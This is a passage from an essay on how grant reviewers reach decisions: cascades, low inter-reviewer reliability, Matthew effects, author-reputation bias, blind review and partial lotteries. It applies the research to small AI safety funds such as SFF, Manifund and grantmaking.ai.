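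The first two reviewers both endorse 49% of the good projects and 9% of the bad ones. A project with two endorsements has a 0.09/0.58 = 15.5% chance of being bad. After nine more endorsements, the chance is still 15.5%. If all eleven reviewers had endorsed the project without seeing each other's verdicts, the chance would be about 1 in 11,000.

Independent reviewers rarely agree so completely, so a fairer comparison is with a majority vote.

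| How reviewers decide | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 30% |
| Majority of three independent reviewers | 21.6% |
| Majority of five | 16.3% |
| Cascade, however many people join it | 15.5% |
| Majority of eleven | 7.8% |

Eleven reviewers who follow each other's judgments are about as reliable as five who judge independently. Two early rejections can also cause a good project to be turned down, because later reviewers follow them.

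Unknown applicants may face a worse version of this problem, because in most grant rounds far fewer than half of the proposals deserve money. If only 20% are good, one favourable reading raises the chance that a proposal is good to 37%. A reviewer who endorses only projects that are more likely good than bad will still turn it down, and so will every later reviewer. All eleven reviewers might privately have liked the proposal, but nobody could tell from their verdicts.

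Cascades are also fragile. According to Ohio State University lecture notes on the model, a little new public information can suddenly reverse what everyone does. In the first example, suppose someone publishes an objection that is worth as much as one unfavourable reading. The next reviewer with unfavourable evidence then has two readings on each side and goes with their own. A written objection that others can check may therefore break a cascade when another bare vote could not.

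This gives some protection to funders whose evaluators explain their decisions. But the model is too optimistic in another way, because its reviewers know exactly which verdicts were copied. That is much harder to tell in a real round, such as the one where Mowshowitz saw SFF's evaluators repeat each other's conclusions.

### Visible popularity in a music market

Manifund's records can't show whether a first donation causes later ones, because each project's fundraising can be observed only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a website where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard before. Some participants saw what earlier participants had chosen, and others did not. The researchers split those who saw earlier choices into separate groups, each starting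 with no downloads, so they could observe how the same songs fared several times.

When the researchers made other people's choices more influential, the gap between hits and failures grew and hits became harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result.

Listeners can download a song for free and don't have to explain their taste to a donor. Evaluators at a small fund have more reason to think carefully, and they often know the applicant's work. But a research proposal is much harder to judge than a song, and a hurried evaluator may rely more on other people's opinions. The experiment's most useful lesson for funders is probably that the fate of a decent proposal could depend on who happened to comment first, while outstanding and hopeless ones would mostly get the right decision anyway.

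### How often reviewers agree

Who speaks first matters less when reviewers would usually reach the same view on their own. To test whether they do, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers, compared the scores and written comments, and found no agreement about quality. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

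According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a university report on the study, each reviewer was consistent in turning strengths and weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed in how they did it. Two weaknesses might lower an application's score far more with one reviewer than with another. This is a bigger problem for funds that average raw scores than for SFF.

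The finding is less damning than it sounds, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, some at the first attempt and others after revision, so the reviewers were trying to separate good proposals from very good ones. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, examined 72 applications to another biomedical programme, each with three reviewers. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, was 0.37 or 0.43 over the full range, depending on the method of estimation. For the best applications alone, the estimates were lower and sometimes exactly zero. Reviewers can therefore be helpful in judging a full range of applications even if they seem unable to rank the best ones.

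*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found lower reliability even across all applications, using 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the reviews each application received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. The three smaller funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

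These numbers come from the Spearman–Brown formula. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*). The table uses two values of *r*, one typical of the Norwegian funders and the other close to the value Erosheva and colleagues found.

| Reviewers per application | If one review has reliability 0.2 | If one review has reliability 0.4 |
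|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Small AI safety funds are mostly near the top of this table. In 2023 one manager and the chair handled most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, and a typical AI grant at Coefficient needs two people. If their judgements are no more consistent than those of the Norwegian reviewers, a rejection from one fund is weak evidence of a proposal's quality, and the applicant should try another.

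AI safety grant reviewers may judge more consistently because they often know the applicant and each other's standards, but people who share friends and assumptions can agree without being right. Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject to agree more than general panel members, but the experts disagreed about 15% more. The researchers also stress that some disagreement is healthy, because reviewers who know different things should notice different things. SFF's reliance on the most enthusiastic evaluator works much better when disagreement comes from these differences in knowledge than when it is random.

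In the peer-review data behind *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of the poorer cases, but in 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This pattern held regardless of the reviewers' expertise. At grantmaking.ai, for example, a different set of reviewers would probably have rejected many of the same applications, but could easily have chosen different ones to fund from the rest.

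### What happens to those who narrowly win or lose

An unreliable decision does more damage if it affects later ones. Recognition goes disproportionately to people who already have it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Two equally able researchers can end up with very different levels of recognition because one had an early success.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied applicants for €250,000 grants that the Dutch national research council awards to people who have recently finished a PhD. The council ranks applicants by score and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same scores, so which of them win is close to random. The researchers followed both groups for years.

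| Outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. They had not published more or been cited more, so a better research record doesn't seem to explain the difference.

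Some of the gap arose because the losers applied less often than the winners. If they had applied as often, with their success rate per applicant unchanged, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant, closing roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points. Reviewers' respect for the earlier grant may explain much of the rest, although the grant could also have given winners time to write a better proposal.

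Later evidence suggests that reviewers are less responsible for this pattern. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Across all applicants, 26% of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15% of the others. Among applicants close to the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. An earlier grant did not raise reviewers' scores for later applications. The main difference was that early winners were more likely to apply again. For an applicant of average quality, the modelled chance of reapplying within five years was 36% after a success and 29% after a rejection.

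The two studies are hard to compare exactly, because Bol and colleagues counted grants from both Dutch and European funders, while Traag and colleagues could not follow people from one funder to another. But the effect looks real. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study from June 2026, also found that early winners later raised more research income. Their publications did not generally improve, although women who won gained more citations than women who didn't.

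In AI safety, the discouragement could easily be worse, because an unaffiliated researcher has no university salary to fall back on. The effect on reviewers may also be stronger at a small fund, since the evaluators remember who has had grants before and often know who gave them. But they may also know what the person did with the money, which is much better evidence than the grant itself.

Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came to being funded, which would take almost no extra work for a fund that already scores its applications. An applicant who learns that they missed the threshold by a tenth of a point will probably apply again, while one who gets a standard rejection may decide that they aren't wanted in the field.

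### A Nobel laureate and an unknown co-author

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of an author's name on reviewers, which can't be done with records of real grants. The experiment used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Smith and Inoua worked at the same American university, and both helped run the experiment. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the team varied which author's name they saw.

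The cleanest comparison is among reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author, so the name couldn't have affected who agreed to review. They then received the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

| Name on the paper | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

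All the reviewers read the same paper, but those who saw Smith's name even rated its information as newer and its conclusions as better supported. The researchers think this is a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author spreads to everything else. Few of the reviewers can have known Smith personally, so fame alone seems to have produced the effect.

These figures describe one paper at one journal, and the gap in reputation between its two authors was unusually large. The figures also don't transfer directly to grants. A reviewer who has a finished paper to read should hardly need to know who wrote it. A proposal describes work that hasn't been done yet, and the applicant's record is one of the best clues to whether they will do it, so some preference for known people is reasonable. But reviewers also have to guess more about a proposal than about a paper, which gives an applicant's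 reputation more room to bias their judgment. In a small fund, friendship can add to that bias.

More encouragingly for unknown researchers, reviewers in the experiment who saw Inoua's name in the invitation and agreed to review the paper judged it less harshly than those who saw the name only when they opened it. Evaluators may be more lenient towards a stranger's work when they choose to look at it than when they have to. This is a point in favour of regrantors and SFF's Speculators, who can pick whatever interests them, as long as some of them are interested in strangers' work.

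### When reviewers and references are right

Expert judgement can still have value. The best-known evidence for this is a 2015 article by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints with explanations. They studied 137,215 NIH grants made between 1980 and 2008 to see whether projects with better review scores produced better results.

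Li and Agha found that, among grants in the same field and year, a reviewers' score that was worse by one standard deviation, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 19.6% fewer citations. The difference shrank to 14.8% when they controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, grants, experience, institution, gender and ethnicity. These controls cover most of what a reviewer could learn from a CV, but about three quarters of the difference remained, which suggests that the reviewers had noticed something in the proposals themselves.

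Citations can reflect fame as well as quality, so the comparison can't completely remove the effect of reputation. The reviewers' skill also seems to have been very uneven. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, describes a reanalysis which found that scores predicted success only for the top 2% of grants. Among all grants in the top fifth, where most funders have to set their cutoff, choosing the higher-scored of two projects would have identified the more successful one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

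Li and Agha also found evidence in favour of individual discretion. NIH staff had made exceptions to fund about 1% of the grants despite very poor scores, and these projects did better than their scores predicted. The staff presumably knew something the scores had missed. But the group is small and NIH staff rarely make such exceptions, so a fund where one person can approve anything shouldn't assume that all its hunches will turn out as well.

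Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so a funder that allows only neutral outsiders to judge may choose worse projects. The American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* uses a chart from the study to show that reviewers who had cited an applicant's earlier work were better at telling which projects would succeed.

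This study is closer than most to the situation of a small fund, where evaluators often know the applicants' research well. But citing someone's papers is a much weaker tie than sharing a house or a former employer with them, and with closer ties, bias could outweigh the benefit of knowledge. Li also told the American Economic Association that a clubby field may discourage people from applying. Comparing applicants can't detect that effect, because it leaves out the people who never applied.

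A reference from a former supervisor has an advantage over a reviewer's impression because the supervisor has watched the researcher for months, including when the work went badly. Suppose the supervisor is right 90% of the time. In the cascade example, where half the projects are good and each reviewer is right 70% of the time, one favourable reference would outweigh two unfavourable reviews, leaving a 62% chance that the project is good. This assumes that the supervisor doesn't praise every former student.

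Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked owners of very small businesses in India to rank each other, and also ran a cash grant experiment. Extra capital earned an average return of 9.4% a month, but an estimated 24–30% for owners whose peers had ranked them in the top third. The peers knew who would use money well, and an outside funder could have learned it by asking them. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, later reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

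In an earlier version of the study, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2016) reported that when people knew money depended on their rankings, they favoured their relatives and close friends, which made the rankings much less valuable. Three changes improved accuracy: paying people for correct predictions, having them give their rankings in public, and asking them to report on each other's reports.

SFF's rewards for successful Speculators and Manifund's public explanations resemble two of these changes. But the Indian researchers could check predictions against profits within months, while a theory of how to align AI systems may take years to prove useful, so SFF has to reward agreement with later evaluators instead. The experiment still gives funders good reason to ask for references and to ask how the referee knows the applicant.

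### Hidden names

Hiding names removes the advantage that Smith's name gave the paper. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that it also helps newcomers. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 21,535 articles at 71 leading computer science conferences, some of which hid authors' names from reviewers. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its articles when reviewers could see names, even after adjustment for the conference's size, age and reputation. Conferences choose their own rules, so those that hide names may welcome newcomers in other ways too.

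The case for hiding authors' names to help unknown researchers is weaker than it first looks. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, the name of the unknown author, Inoua, attracted milder reviewers, which offset part of the harm it did him. After adjusting for this, the researchers no longer found a statistically significant benefit to him from hiding the names. Smith, the famous author, clearly did worse when his name was hidden.

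Anonymous review would also be hard at a small fund. Evaluators may recognise the project from a conversation or a forum post, and the Alignment Project and BlueDot both rely on applicants' earlier work. Hiding that work would remove useful evidence, particularly for applicants who have no institution and whose strongest evidence is a tool they have already released. As a compromise, evaluators could score a short research plan without the applicant's name, then read the rest of the application. If an evaluator raises the score sharply after seeing the name, they should at least be able to say which part of the applicant's record explains the change.

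### Scores before discussion

Discussion leads reviewers on a panel to agree, but it doesn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement before and after reviewers met in simulated panels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Before the meetings, agreement between individuals was 0.084. Afterwards it was 0.665 among members of the same panel but −0.052 between panels, which means that different panels did not agree with each other. A committee's agreement is therefore not enough to show an applicant that its decision was sound, because another committee could have agreed just as firmly on the opposite.

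Reviewers agreed more closely in a much larger set of real decisions. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, analysed 24,897 proposals to a European Union programme. Three experts scored each proposal separately, then met to agree on a joint score. The joint score was usually very close to the average of the separate ones, so it is unclear what the meetings added. Reviewers typically differed from that average by only about 5 points out of 100, but small differences can change the ranking when many proposals have similar scores.

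The easiest remedy for a small fund is to hide scores until every evaluator has entered one, as grantmaking.ai could have done. Evaluators can still talk afterwards, which is useful when one of them has learned something the others don't know. SFF could save its evaluators' curves before the first meeting and compare them with the final ones. Neither step helps much if the evaluators have already heard about the applicants from the same friends.

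More careful reading seems to help only a little. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers assigned to examine an application in depth disagreed only about 6% less than ordinary panel members. They think clearer criteria and a more structured form could help more, but expect modest improvements. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from lasting habits of particular reviewers, so removing a few eccentric ones would hardly reduce disagreement.

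### Partial lotteries

Pier's team proposed a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the winners are drawn at random from the rest. Traag and colleagues also suggest drawing lots among borderline applications, partly because winning or losing should affect an applicant's reputation less when everyone knows it was luck.

The argument for a lottery depends on how well reviewers can rank the proposals that pass the first screening. If they would pick the better of two only 54% of the time, choosing at random would be almost as accurate and would save many hours of debate. The Future Fund's staff spent much of their time on borderline cases in 2022, and a draw could have settled those in minutes. But if evaluators understand a proposal well, a lottery wastes their knowledge. This is a bigger loss at a fund that chooses its evaluators for their knowledge of a small field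 than at a national agency with thousands of applications. A lottery is also a poor way to handle a project that someone credibly believes is dangerous.

A mixed version would suit a round like the one at grantmaking.ai, where reviewers endorsed 91 applications and 33 were funded. The reviewers could have chosen the 12 they felt surest about and drawn the other 21 at random from the remaining 79, giving each of those a 27% chance. After two years, the team could have compared the 21 lottery winners with the 58 who lost. Because the two groups would differ only by luck, the team could learn whether a $30,000 grant keeps people in the field and whether winning one helps them win the next. With groups this small, only a large effect would show up.
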